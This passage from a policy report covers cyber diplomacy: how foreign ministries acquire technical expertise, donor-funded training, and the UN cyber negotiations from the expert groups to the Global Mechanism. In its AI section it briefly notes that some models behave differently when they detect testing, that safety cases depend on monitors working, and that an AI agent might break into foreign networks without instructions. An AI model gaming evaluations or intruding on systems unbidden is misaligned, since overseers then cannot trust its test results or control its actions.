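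This method is a good way to study how a profession formed, because career records don't depend on anyone's memory and documents provide a check on the interviews. But the study covers a single negotiation, so it cannot separate the effect of expertise from other changes at the time. Markoff's account suggests another reason for the early stalemate. The United States opposed Russia's proposals for a decade because it did not want to bargain away its technological options, and it reconsidered after the 2007 attack on Estonia. If she is right, having people who were better at explaining the technology to diplomats would have made little difference in 2004.

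The choice of chair also mattered. James Lewis recalls that the chair of the group that reported in 2010, a veteran of Cold War arms talks, gave up on merging the rival submissions and brought his own new draft each morning. Even so, skilled diplomats could not guarantee a result. The leading states had recognised by the time of the 2016–2017 group that they needed experienced negotiators, but that group still failed. Former diplomats may also remember their own contribution as larger than it was. The safest conclusion is that people who know both fields help a good deal once governments want an agreement, but can do little before then.

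Early choices may matter more for AI than for cyber diplomacy. Willers and Gjesvik argue that the way an issue is first framed settles into routines that are hard to change, and staffing is one of those routines. A ministry that treats advanced AI as an arms control issue will hire arms control specialists, and one that treats it as a trade issue will hire trade lawyers. Neither is likely to employ someone who can interpret the results of a safety test. Willers expects the decisions governments make about AI now to set the course for several decades.

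### Five ways to get expertise

Hiring specialists is the quickest method. Estonia appointed one, Tiirmaa-Klaar, as ambassador. She had already led work on the country's first cybersecurity strategy, helped to write a NATO cyber defence policy and run the cyber policy unit in the EU's diplomatic service. A ministry usually has to pay specialists more than generalists of the same rank, and it loses most of their knowledge when they leave. Tiirmaa-Klaar went on to direct a research institute at a Berlin business school.

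The typical mistake is to give a specialist a negotiator's job. In the talks that led to the UN expert group's 2013 report, some Western governments sent technical experts, while Russia sent a diplomat who had learned to negotiate in the strategic arms talks of the 1980s. Lewis recalls that the Russian at one point got Western experts to disagree with their own countries' positions. Lewis concludes that a diplomat with little technical knowledge will do better in negotiations than a technologist with little diplomatic experience. That seems right, though the mismatch did not prevent the 2013 group from reaching agreement. But a ministry also has to assess technical claims and brief ministers, and a technologist may well be better at that work.

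Training career diplomats avoids that mistake. Nathaniel Fick, the first American cyber ambassador, wrote that the State Department wanted diplomats who understood technology and were willing to take the lead on it, not software engineers. The main drawback is that officers on a course are away from other work and may move to an unrelated post soon afterwards. *Competitive Expertise and Future Diplomacy* (2022), from CIPS, a research centre at the University of Ottawa, found pockets of expertise in the Canadian foreign service but a culture that often treats specialising as incompatible with promotion to senior posts. An ambitious officer in such a ministry will take the course, serve one posting and leave the field. More courses won't help unless the promotion board rewards people for staying for a second and third posting.

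A ministry can also borrow staff from technical agencies, as France's ambassador does with an adviser from the national cybersecurity agency. The ministry gains current knowledge and a contact inside the agency, but the agency loses an experienced person. The arrangement is most likely to break down during a major incident, when the agency wants its expert back and the ministry needs that expert most. The two should agree beforehand which of them will have the expert in that case.

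Science advisers work closer to the minister. The US State Department has had a science and technology adviser to the secretary since 2000. It later brought in tenured professors for a year at a time, which costs the ministry little because their universities keep paying their salaries. But a professor may need much of the year to learn how the department works, and an adviser who isn't part of the decision process often hears about a problem after colleagues have settled it. Lewis recommends that delegations include technical and legal experts if they can afford to, but in most cases not let them lead, and the same advice applies to science advisers.

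Outside researchers cost the least and know a great deal. EU Cyber Direct's *Closing the risk gap* reports that the language states adopt at the UN often comes from researchers and civil society groups, through side events, private conversations and written reports. It advises them to organise early and put technical findings into words that negotiators can use. But a ministry doesn't control their access to the talks or their priorities. In the Global Mechanism, states have objected to the accreditation of several outside groups. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, records complaints that this deprives the talks of relevant knowledge. Other states replied that the agreed rules allow objections and that objections keep the talks from becoming politicised. The chair has since set up a pool of experts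 to support the Mechanism's thematic groups, which may make up for some of the lost knowledge.

Most ministries will need a mixture. A 12-person AI unit might have seven or eight career diplomats, two hired specialists and one or two people on loan from the AI safety institute, plus a small budget for outside research. The diplomats should outnumber the rest because most of the work is persuading other governments. The unit should hire its specialists first, though, because without them it can't tell which courses or outside researchers are good.

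### The distance between incident responders and New York

Liina Areng directs EU CyberNet, an EU-funded programme that Estonia's Information System Authority runs to train officials abroad. She works for a technical agency but spends much of her time on diplomacy. In *Estonia's cyber diplomat stresses need for more 'translators'*, an interview with Thian, she says that in most countries the people who respond to incidents don't know that diplomats in New York are debating voluntary norms for cyberspace. Yet one of those norms, the rule against harming emergency response teams, is meant to protect them.

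A responder who doesn't know the norm exists won't record that an attacker hit an emergency team, so the diplomat has no example to raise at the UN. The diplomat may also promise that the country will share information on an attack within hours, without asking whether the response team has anyone on duty at night.

Areng's remedy is more "translators", people who know the core terms of the technology and also understand regulation and international relations. She thinks trusted contacts matter more than deep technical skill. She says Singapore may be an exception to the general pattern because its foreign ministry and cyber agency seem to work closely together. She also favours small groups of neighbouring countries that face similar threats, such as a Nordic-Baltic consortium in Copenhagen that was preparing to start work when she spoke. These are one practitioner's impressions, but her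 job puts her in contact with agencies on several continents.

Exercises are the most concrete way to introduce the two groups to each other. *Preparing for cyber crises before they occur* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes tabletop exercises that UNIDIR ran in eight Asia-Pacific countries, where officials worked through an imaginary crisis to test their plans and find out who was responsible for what. Tiirmaa-Klaar suggests two simpler steps. A new cyber diplomat should begin by listing every foreign relationship the country's technical agencies already have, and the ministry should set up a working group with those agencies on international issues. A ministry could go further and bring an incident responder to one UN session a year. The responder would learn what the norms are for, and the diplomats could ask the responder what keeping a promise would involve.

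### States with few specialists

Many countries lack the people they need for AI diplomacy. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), which reviews research on this problem, describes four shortages in AI governance: infrastructure, technical talent, participation in international talks, and institutions that can carry out international agreements at home. A government may have a seat in negotiations but lack the staff to use it. In the UN cyber talks, richer states have tried to help by paying for delegates to attend and training them.

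The best documented scheme is the Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship (Women in Cyber). It pays for women diplomats from small, developing and underrepresented states to join their national delegations at UN cyber negotiations, and trains them around the sessions. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which helped to run the scheme, reports in *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship* that the edition covering the second Open-Ended Working Group supported more than 120 women from 55 states. Before the December 2024 session, 47 fellows took a one-day online course in which they practised drafting statements and national positions. UNIDIR then gave 40 women from 34 countries four days of training just before the working group's final session in July 2025 (UNIDIR 2025).

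The evidence that the fellowship had an effect is encouraging but limited. By GFCE's count, women made 37 per cent of delegates' statements at the second working group's first session in 2021 and 53 per cent at its last. But GFCE has an interest in the result, and the share might have risen without the fellowship, because governments were under pressure to send more women anyway. The count also does not measure whether anyone changed a text. A better test would compare states that had fellows with similar states that did not, and check whether the fellows still attended once their funding ended.

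The earlier claim about gender parity needs more caution. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN-run database, the fellowship paid for 30 to 35 women to attend a meeting of the first working group in February 2020, producing the first gender parity in any process of the UN's disarmament committee. But UNIDIR's *Gender in Cyber Diplomacy Factsheet* (2023) counted 414 participants in that working group, of whom only 32 per cent were women. Adding 35 women to that total would raise the share to about 37 per cent, so the fellowship alone could not have produced parity across the whole membership. Both accounts can be true if parity refers to one meeting, or to those who spoke there, and the factsheet counts a different session or everyone who took part.

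Singapore mainly trains officials who already hold responsible jobs. It runs a programme with the UN's disarmament office that includes a fellowship for senior cyber officials, and it hosts the ASEAN–Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence. David Koh, head of Singapore's cyber agency, writes in the handbook that the $23 million centre teaches policy, operational, technical and diplomatic skills to officials from inside and outside South East Asia. He also writes that in 2018 ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental body, became the first regional group to subscribe in principle to the UN's 11 norms. Ministers made that decision at a conference Singapore hosts every year, so Singapore's diplomacy may have contributed more to it than its courses did.

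The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise tries to keep track of who is training whom, so that donors don't all offer the same workshop to the same ministry. It also gives trainers a place to compare methods. Areng says the receiving country should choose the subject and its own agency should lead, advice she bases partly on Estonia's experience in the 1990s with foreign advisers who preached at it. Her team pairs each European expert with a local practitioner and tells participants that they are free to reject the experts' advice.

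### What happened when donors cut funds

Carnegie Endowment (2025) called capacity building arguably cyber diplomacy's greatest tangible achievement, in an otherwise unfavourable assessment of 20 years of work. By then the United States, the largest national supporter of capacity building, was already cutting back. In early 2025 the US Agency for International Development cancelled contracts for more than a dozen programmes, worth over $175 million, that helped partner countries with cybersecurity and secure internet infrastructure (The Cipher Brief, 2025). The foreign aid freeze also affected money managed by the State Department's cyber bureau, including funds for a planned project to help foreign governments assess undersea cables and choose safe suppliers (The Cipher Brief, 2025).

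The United States then withdrew from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. The administration argued that many such bodies have overlapping mandates or little accountability. ITIF, a Washington think tank, replied in *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026) that the country had given up channels for coordination that other forums don't provide. Just Security argued that the Women in Cyber programme had also served American interests, because it cultivated diplomats from underrepresented countries, which increased the influence of the governments that paid for it. This is probably true, and it gives the receiving governments a reason to want several sponsors.

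The fellowship had several sponsoring governments, and it survived. GFCE listed seven, including the United States. By March 2026, the list in interface's *UNIDIR Women in Cyber Fellowship Training Session* (2026) had six, without the United States, and the programme was working with UNIDIR. No other sponsor was in place to take over the cancelled American contracts. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) lists restoring the State Department's money and staff for cyber diplomacy and capacity building among its top five recommendations to Congress and the administration.

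Nobody has measured whether the cuts led to more successful attacks or lower attendance at the UN. The damage may take years to appear, as trained officials change jobs and no one replaces them. The difficulty is partly that cyber training has never had a secure place in aid budgets. Tiirmaa-Klaar writes that development agencies often regard cybersecurity as a national security matter and leave it to others, and she wants official aid statistics to list it separately. AI safety could easily be neglected in the same way, since an aid agency will see it as security and a defence ministry will see training foreign diplomats as aid.

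### What a diplomat needs to judge about AI

A diplomat working on advanced AI doesn't need to write code, but will keep meeting three kinds of technical claim.

Evaluation results, which come from tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, come up most often. Suppose a foreign government reports that a new model from one of its country's developers failed to help novices plan a biological attack. The diplomat should ask whether the testers left the model's safeguards switched on. If they did, the result shows what an ordinary customer would get, but is only weak evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The diplomat should also ask who ran the test and how hard they tried. A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or an extra tool may bring the ability out next month. Some models also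 behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plant operators have written them for decades. In a safety case for an AI model, a developer might argue that the model could help a hacker, but that a monitoring system blocks such requests, so the risk is acceptable. That argument depends on whether the monitor works. A good reader finds the claim that the conclusion most depends on and asks what evidence supports it. Many lawyers and diplomats already have this skill.

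Compute means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Proposals for international rules often use it as a threshold, because governments can estimate it from the number of chips and the time they run. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that rate:

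100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

At that speed the data centre would pass the EU's threshold in about three days, and a threshold ten times higher in about a month. A diplomat who can do this sum will see that a promise to give 30 days' notice has to apply before training begins. They should also know that compute measures the size of the training run and only roughly indicates what the model can do. Developers find ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, and a model can often do better on a hard task when given longer to work on it.

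Diplomats can learn these questions in a week, but not how to answer them. UNIDIR runs a week-long Women in AI Fellowship in Geneva that covers technology, policy and law and includes visits to AI laboratories. It takes about 30 diplomats a year. The June 2026 course had 33 participants from 32 countries and one regional organisation (UNIDIR, 2026). In 2025, more than 260 people from 90 countries applied, nearly nine for each place, which suggests that the shortage of teaching is more urgent than any shortage of interest.

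Governments should not rely only on short courses abroad. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) urges governments outside the rich world to fund local think tanks, research centres at their own universities and fellowships for policymakers. It cites the Global Center on AI Governance, which opened in South Africa in 2024 and does policy research across Africa, and AI Safety Asia, which trains civil servants. Such institutions take longer to build than a fellowship takes to complete, but they leave a country with people who can advise future diplomats as well as current ones. Some existing cyber training is also expanding to include AI. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR and Malaysia join forces on AI and cybersecurity*, reports that UNIDIR and Malaysia's cyber agency held a three-day workshop on both subjects in November 2026.

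### Drawing on an AI safety institute

In countries that have an AI safety institute, it is the obvious place to find people who can answer the questions. Areng's warning applies here, because an institute's testers may know as little about the diplomats' talks as incident responders know about the UN norms. Exchanging staff would help, with one tester working in the ministry and one diplomat in the institute. So would a short note with each major evaluation, stating in plain words what the government can and can't safely claim abroad based on its results.

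For important talks, a tester should travel with the delegation and sit behind the lead diplomat. Each government should also find out beforehand whom the other side is sending, to avoid a mismatch like the one at the 2024 AI talks in Geneva, where the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent mainly diplomats.

Two things limit how closely the ministry and the institute should work together. Institutes see unreleased models under agreements with developers, and may not be free to share what they learn, even with colleagues in government. If testers also negotiate, other governments may suspect them of shaping their results to help their side. The institute should therefore settle its own findings and leave the ministry to decide how to use them. Countries without an institute could share one with their neighbours, much as the Nordic and Baltic states plan to share work on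 cyber threats.

### Pay and the pace of change

Gjesvik warns that small countries easily lose good people to well-paid private jobs. Areng is less worried, and regards staff moving between government and companies as an asset for Estonia, as long as they stay in the country. Those who go to companies learn how to build services that customers want, remember how government works, and can come back to help in a crisis. Estonia's defence league has a volunteer cyber unit that uses their skills.

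Her condition is much harder to meet in AI. Every country has banks, telecoms firms and hospitals that need cybersecurity staff, so someone who leaves the ministry can easily find work nearby. The leading AI developers are concentrated in a few cities, mostly in the United States and China, and a specialist who joins one will often emigrate. Those who return may hold shares in a company whose conduct they would have to judge. A ministry that wants to work with them again will need rules on selling shares and on which files they may handle.

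Most ministries cannot match AI developers' salaries, but they can pay a supplement for scarce skills. They can also offer fixed terms of two or three years, which suit people who want to serve for a time without giving up their careers. Ministries should plan for departures too. If only one person in the unit can interpret an evaluation, that ability is lost when the person resigns, so a second officer should sit in on the specialist's work from the beginning.

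Training goes out of date faster in AI than it did in cyber because the technology changes faster. A diplomat who learned the 11 norms in 2015 could still use them ten years later, but one who starts a three-year posting on AI will see several generations of models. Initial training should concentrate on the questions to ask about evaluations and safety cases, since these will stay useful longer than any particular answer. After that, the unit needs regular briefings, perhaps half a day a month with the institute, and the ministry should protect that time when staff are busy.

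Gjesvik suggests in the NUPI article that a small country such as Norway can probably gain influence only by specialising in a few areas. He says high ambitions more often fail because the organisation behind them isn't in place. For AI, a small ministry might learn a great deal about testing models and rely on partners' knowledge of chips. It could then send the same two or three people to every meeting on testing, for long enough that other delegations start to ask for their advice.

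## Negotiating rules at the United Nations, from expert groups to a permanent forum

The UN General Assembly has six main committees. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, the Second with economic matters, and the Third with human rights and crime. Russia raised information technology in the First Committee in 1998. Its foreign minister had just written to the Secretary-General about "information weapons", whose effects he thought might be comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. The resulting resolution passed without a vote and did little more than invite governments to send their views.

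The United States preferred the other committees. In the early 2000s it backed resolutions on the criminal misuse of computers in the Third Committee and on a "culture of cybersecurity" in the Second, but neither series led to talks about what states themselves may do. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, an article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, traces the disagreement to the two sides' interests. Russia and China have long wanted a binding treaty, mainly to restrain the United States and its allies, while the United States wanted to keep its options open. A disarmament committee suited Russia's aim of restraining other countries because its purpose is to limit weapons.

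The First Committee already had a standard way of studying new threats, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The General Assembly has used such groups on security questions since 1968. Their members, usually diplomats, meet behind closed doors for a year or two and issue a report only if they all agree. The cyber groups became the UN's longest-running series of this kind.

The choice of committee also limited the talks to threats to international peace and security, so a separate UN committee handled crime and drafted a convention on it. States first listed ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, among the threats in their UN progress reports in 2023, when it had already crippled government ministries in Costa Rica.

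The committee often votes on its texts. According to the United Nations, it put 49 of 63 to a recorded vote in 2025. But the cyber groups that the General Assembly created on the committee's advice worked by consensus. A majority could therefore set up a forum over its rivals' objections but could not force the forum to reach agreement.

### The six expert groups

| Years | Experts | Chair from | Result |
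|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 | Russia | No agreement |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | Russia | Report recommending further work on norms and confidence-building measures |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | Australia | Report accepting that international law applies |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | Brazil | Report with 11 norms |
| 2016–2017 | 25 | Germany | No agreement |
| 2019–2021 | 25 | Brazil | Report explaining the norms in more detail |

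The experts in the first group could not agree on whether to discuss the military use of information technology, or on whether the talks should cover the content of information as well as the networks that carry it. They reported only that the issues were too complex for them to reach consensus.

The second group aimed lower. Its 2010 report recommended more discussion of norms, confidence-building measures, exchanges of information about national laws, help for poorer countries and work on a common vocabulary. These recommendations did not restrain states, but they gave the next group an agenda.

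In 2013 the third group of experts found that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. This was a real concession by Russia, which had argued for years that the technology needed new law. The experts also affirmed that a state's sovereignty extends to the networks on its territory, which mattered to Russia and China. Neither side had to say what these principles meant in practice. A government could, for example, accept that the Charter's ban on the use of force covers cyber operations and still deny that any particular operation amounted to force.

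The fourth group moved from law to conduct and wrote the 11 norms. Its report also listed the main principles of the law of war (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) without naming that body of law. The General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus, so a text that 20 experts had written in private became a reference point for every member state.

The fifth group had to explain how international law applies, and it broke down in June 2017. The experts disagreed about three areas of law:

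- **Self-defence.** The Charter lets a state use force in response to an armed attack. The experts could not agree to say that a cyber operation might count as one.
- **Countermeasures.** A state that suffers an unlawful act may respond with a non-violent act that would normally be unlawful too, such as disrupting the servers behind an intrusion, to make the other side stop.
- **International humanitarian law.** This is the law of war, which among other things forbids attacks on civilians. Some experts feared that applying it to cyberspace would make war there seem legitimate.

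Cuba's expert said publicly that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and let states punish others based on their own accusations. Michele Markoff, the American expert, said that governments which refused to confirm these rules seemed to believe they could act without limits. Both positions reflected interests as well as principles. A country with good intelligence and strong cyber forces gains from a clear right to respond, while one that expects to be accused, or cannot check the evidence against it, has more to fear from it.

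The sixth group avoided a second collapse by agreeing on less. In 2021 its members named international humanitarian law and noted that it applies only in armed conflict, but left out countermeasures. They added guidance on what each of the 11 norms requires. They also put national views on the law in a separate document, where each government could explain its own position in detail without the others' approval. More states have published their positions since, including South Korea and Thailand shortly before the July 2025 agreement, according to ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*.

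### What the 11 norms ask for

| Type | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Restraint (3) | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts; not damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law; not harm emergency response teams or use their own teams for attacks |
| Care at home (4) | Protect their own critical infrastructure; respect human rights online, including privacy; keep supply chains secure; encourage people to report software flaws responsibly |
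| Cooperation (3) | Work together on stability and security; exchange information and help to prosecute criminal and terrorist uses; answer requests for help when another country's critical infrastructure comes under attack |
| Judgement (1) | Consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was responsible |

Only three of the 11 norms are prohibitions. The rest are commitments to make an effort or take care, and they constrain a state's military and intelligence agencies very little. The most important prohibition, on damaging critical infrastructure, covers only acts that breach international law, so what it prohibits depends on the legal questions that kept the 2017 group from reaching agreement.

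It also leaves room for argument about a common practice. A state may hide inactive malicious software in a rival's power grid for use in a war, then claim that it has damaged nothing. In February 2025 the United States accused China at the UN of doing this to American infrastructure. The Chinese delegate asked whether the United States would state that it had never done the same to anyone. *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a RUSI collection by six specialists who followed the talks, reports the exchange.

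### The split of 2018 and the return to one forum

After the 2017 failure, Russia proposed an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) and the United States proposed a sixth GGE. The General Assembly approved both in December 2018, the Russian proposal by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12. Many governments evidently voted for both. They had little reason to refuse a forum that would finally include them, and they did not want to close the one that had produced the norms.

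The two bodies had overlapping mandates and could easily have produced conflicting rules, but both adopted reports by consensus in 2021, the OEWG in March and the GGE in May. They shared some support staff, and all 25 countries in the GGE could also attend the OEWG. The OEWG added little of substance, but its report committed the whole UN membership to a framework that groups of 15 to 25 experts had written.

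By then states were already competing over what should come next. In 2020 France and Egypt led a proposal for a programme of action, modelled on a UN programme on small arms. It would be a permanent forum with regular reviews, focused on carrying out existing commitments. Russia instead secured a second OEWG, for 2021 to 2025, before the first had finished its work, and later argued for making the format permanent. China suggested a mix of general and specialised meetings.

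Supporters of the programme of action won votes in the General Assembly, but the Assembly left the programme's scope and structure for the second OEWG to decide by consensus. In practice, this gave opponents a veto over its design.

The second OEWG held 11 sessions under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN. Gafoor sought agreement in stages, and the group adopted a progress report in each of its first three years, each adding a little to the last. The 2023 report recognised the danger of ransomware. The 2024 report mentioned commercial hacking tools, a few months after France and Britain had started a separate initiative on them. It also listed eight confidence-building measures and set out most of the design for a permanent forum. When delegates arrived for the last session in July 2025, they had already agreed on much of the deal a year earlier. They finished early on the final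 day, although many had expected the talks to run late.

To reach the deal, states dropped a proposed thematic group on international law. They also left out a widely supported checklist for putting the norms into practice, as part of a compromise over wording on new norms. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) warns that the concessions made to reach consensus raised serious concerns. But a single forum was better than the likely alternative. Without a deal, each side could have used its votes in the General Assembly to create its own body, as in 2018, and small delegations would have had to follow both.

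### How the Global Mechanism works

The General Assembly later endorsed the agreement in resolution 80/16. The Global Mechanism has no end date and works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, it holds a week-long plenary, open to all states, and a week of meetings for its two thematic groups. A review conference in the fifth year, which Meyer provisionally dates to 2031, can change how the forum works, including the number of groups and their subjects. The forum's chair serves for two years.

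The plenary discusses threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity building, much as the OEWG did. The two thematic groups come from the programme of action. One addresses specific problems in network security and can draw on all five subjects, and the other covers capacity building. Both groups are informal and allow remote participation, but only the plenary can take decisions, which it does by consensus. Adding a third group would also require consensus.

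An early draft of the agreement would have placed the thematic groups immediately before or after the plenary, so that specialists from national capitals needed to travel only once. Negotiators dropped this plan in the final negotiations and left the timing open. In 2026 the plenary met in July and the groups are due to meet on 7–11 December, so a government that wants its experts at both has to pay for two trips to New York.

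### What the 2026 sessions settled

States met on 30 and 31 March to organise the new forum. They elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as chair, and confirmed the timetable, the two thematic groups and the rule that all decisions require consensus. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) reports that Russia, with Iran's support, wanted this rule to cover everything the groups do, including their agendas and their use of outside experts.

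States could not agree on an agenda for July. López's draft followed the five subjects, but Iran and Russia wanted one item to match a particular paragraph of the founding text more closely. The EU and Canada replied that singling out one paragraph would reopen the bargain. The dispute lasted until the first morning of the July session, when states adopted an agenda for both the 2026 and 2027 plenaries.

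The most serious dispute was over how to appoint the leaders of the thematic groups. López planned to hold informal consultations and then appoint two co-facilitators for each group, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The EU, Japan, Egypt, Senegal and many others supported her. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, Russia, Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba insisted that member states approve the appointments by consensus. Iran pointed out that an early draft of the OEWG's report had let the chair make the appointments, and that negotiators had deliberately removed this provision. The final text therefore left the question open, and each side could claim that the text supported its view.

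By July López had appointed diplomats from Australia and Egypt to lead the first group, and from Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the second. Most delegations welcomed the choice, but Nicaragua and Venezuela still argued that states should have elected or formally approved the co-facilitators. China's delegate said that nobody had appointed facilitators without consensus in the decades since the issue reached the UN. The appointments stood, but delegations continued to disagree about whether López had the right to make them.

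China made a similar argument about choosing topics. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the week's second meeting, China's delegate objected to letting the chair choose the subjects with the most support, because this would turn consensus into a kind of vote. The delegate said that either everyone should agree on the topics or each country should be free to raise its own. Brazil, New Zealand and Kiribati wanted a short list. Kiribati's delegate said that small delegations could not follow an endless series of subtopics.

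The chair's approach has largely prevailed so far. She sent out topics at the end of August and guiding questions in November. UNIDIR lists the first group's subject as emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure, and the second's as the basic skills and institutions needed to protect it. Both subjects concern critical infrastructure, which is close to Germany's suggestion that the two groups start from the same problem.

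The July session left open what will happen to the groups' conclusions. Brazil asked for a clear procedure for passing recommendations to the plenary. Germany suggested an oral update, with written recommendations where states had agreed on them. Colombia had proposed in March that each group separate the points everyone agreed on from those still under discussion. López said at the end of the week that she would keep consulting on this before the 2027 plenary. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, she also asked delegations not to let consensus become "an endless negotiation over every word" of her proposals.

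### Why agreement was so difficult

Hostility between the great powers made the meetings slower and more unpleasant, but it didn't determine which of them succeeded. The 11 norms came a year after Russia annexed Crimea, and states agreed on the Global Mechanism during Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told delegates in July that cyber security stood out among her responsibilities because states had regularly found consensus on it even in bad times.

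The content of the proposed text mattered more. States could agree on a text that stated a principle without applying it, recommended good practice or set up further talks, but not on one that would have limited how they could respond to an attack or given rivals a clearer right to respond to their own attacks. Even the successful second OEWG made almost no progress on how international law applies. Talita Dias says in the RUSI collection that supporters of a new treaty and defenders of existing law treated the two as alternatives when states could have pursued both.

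The parties have also never agreed on what they are negotiating about. For Russia and China, "information security" includes control over content that might destabilize the government. The United States and European countries use the term "cybersecurity" and focus on protecting networks, partly because they suspect that rules on content would justify censorship. The UN uses the phrase "security of and in the use of information and communications technologies", which lets each side avoid the other's term.

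Under the consensus rule, a disagreement on one point could hold up others. States that wanted new norms could block progress on carrying out the old ones, as they did with the checklist. The rule also makes minor appointments worth fighting over. When no state can be outvoted on the final text, a state's best chance to influence it comes earlier, when someone chooses the topic and writes the first draft. Russia and China have consistently demanded consensus on procedure too for this reason, not merely to obstruct.

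Some of the resistance comes from inside governments. The security researcher Dave Aitel wrote in 2017 that the real problem is that "every government disagrees internally" (quoted in Devanny 2025, *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*). Diplomats negotiate restraint while colleagues in the armed forces and intelligence agencies try to keep their options open. A delegation may therefore arrive with instructions to support a norm but ensure that it forbids nothing its own government does.

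### A small group or every state

Small groups wrote nearly all the rules. Four of the six GGEs produced reports, and those reports contain the norms, the detailed guidance and the finding on international law. The two open groups mainly endorsed and explained those rules and added practical measures.

Time is one reason. Delegations made 324 statements over nine meetings at the July 2026 plenary. If a UN meeting lasts about three hours, that left roughly five minutes for each statement, which is enough to state a position but not to work through a draft with someone who disagrees. A group of 25 with the same nine meetings would have more than an hour per member.

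But a small group does not guarantee agreement. One group of 15 failed to agree in 2005 and one of 25 failed in 2017, while two other groups of 15 and another of 25 succeeded. All of them included the five permanent members of the Security Council, so the states most likely to disagree were always present.

Small groups also create resentment among those left out. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* describes "swing states", including India, Brazil and South Africa, which belong to neither main camp and which both try to win over. Russia offered them and all other states a permanent place in the discussion, which probably helped it win the 2018 vote so easily. Once states had seats in an open forum, nobody could realistically take those seats away. The UN has not convened another GGE on this subject since the last one finished in 2021.

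The UN got its best results when it used a small group first and a large one afterwards. Experts drafted the norms in 2015, and the first OEWG brought in the whole membership six years later. The Mechanism's thematic groups could do some of the drafting that the GGEs once did, but they are open to every state and have no authority to settle a text. Most of the drafting will probably move to informal groups of interested countries, which will then bring a joint paper to New York.

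### A deadline or a permanent forum

A deadline makes governments decide, but they may decide not to agree. The GGEs of 2005 and 2017 both reached the end of their mandates without agreeing on a report. Temporary mandates can also distract delegations from the subject. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes how delegations to the second OEWG repeatedly worked on what would replace the group when they could have worked on ICT security itself.

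A permanent forum ends that argument and can take up new technologies without a new mandate. But it also removes the end-of-session deadlines that pushed states to agree. EU Cyber Direct hopes that regular checkpoints will replace that pressure, because governments will have to show what they have done since the last one. That seems optimistic, as a review conference several years away is easy to ignore and governments face no consequences for arriving with little to report.

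The second OEWG suggests a more practical answer. Its annual reports gave negotiators regular small deadlines, and a state that lost an argument in one report could try again in the next. Eugene Tan, who followed the confidence-building talks for the RUSI collection, attributes their progress to this gradual build-up of agreement. The OEWG was temporary, but a permanent body could work the same way if its chair asks for a short agreed text each year.

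### New rules or better use of the old ones

States have added no norms to the 2015 list. Some proposed new ones on topics such as election interference and AI, but many supporters of new norms also wanted a binding treaty, so opponents of a treaty saw the proposals as a first step towards one. In July 2025 states reached a compromise that allowed both sides to continue as before. They agreed that they could develop further norms over time and that this should not affect their work on the existing 11.

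Most governments now say they want to focus on implementation. At the March session, more than 20 delegations asked for practical work, and only China stressed that developing the framework further is equally important. EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026) describes a paper in which the EU gave examples of how its members apply the norms. In July, Kiribati's delegate argued that states should consolidate before they expand.

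Implementation is politically easier than agreeing new norms, and more useful for countries with few specialists. A list of steps for protecting a power grid helps them more than a twelfth norm would. But focusing on implementation favours governments that are content with the 2015 list, and it assumes that the list covers the main dangers. The experts wrote the list for operations that people direct, and did not consider an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network without instructions. It is unclear whether a state could be said to have "knowingly" allowed that.

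### Whether the talks achieved much

Devanny makes the fullest case against the talks. He thinks the norms mostly state the obvious, and that governments routinely break the few that demand restraint. Cybercrime has grown since states agreed not to let others misuse their territory, and the practice of hiding malicious software in foreign infrastructure appears to have worsened. Publicly blaming culprits seems to deter few of them, and harbouring criminals has done little damage to Russia's reputation worldwide. He expects more from regional and bilateral work, smaller forums and pressure on states that misbehave.

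Louise Marie Hurel, who works on cyber policy at RUSI, replies that critics apply the wrong test. UN diplomacy builds a shared set of references, and a term gains weight as more agreed texts use it. Governments then use those terms elsewhere. France cited breaches of the norms in its first public attribution of a cyber operation, and Czechia has done the same. Without the 2015 list of norms, each would have had to explain why others should consider the conduct wrong.

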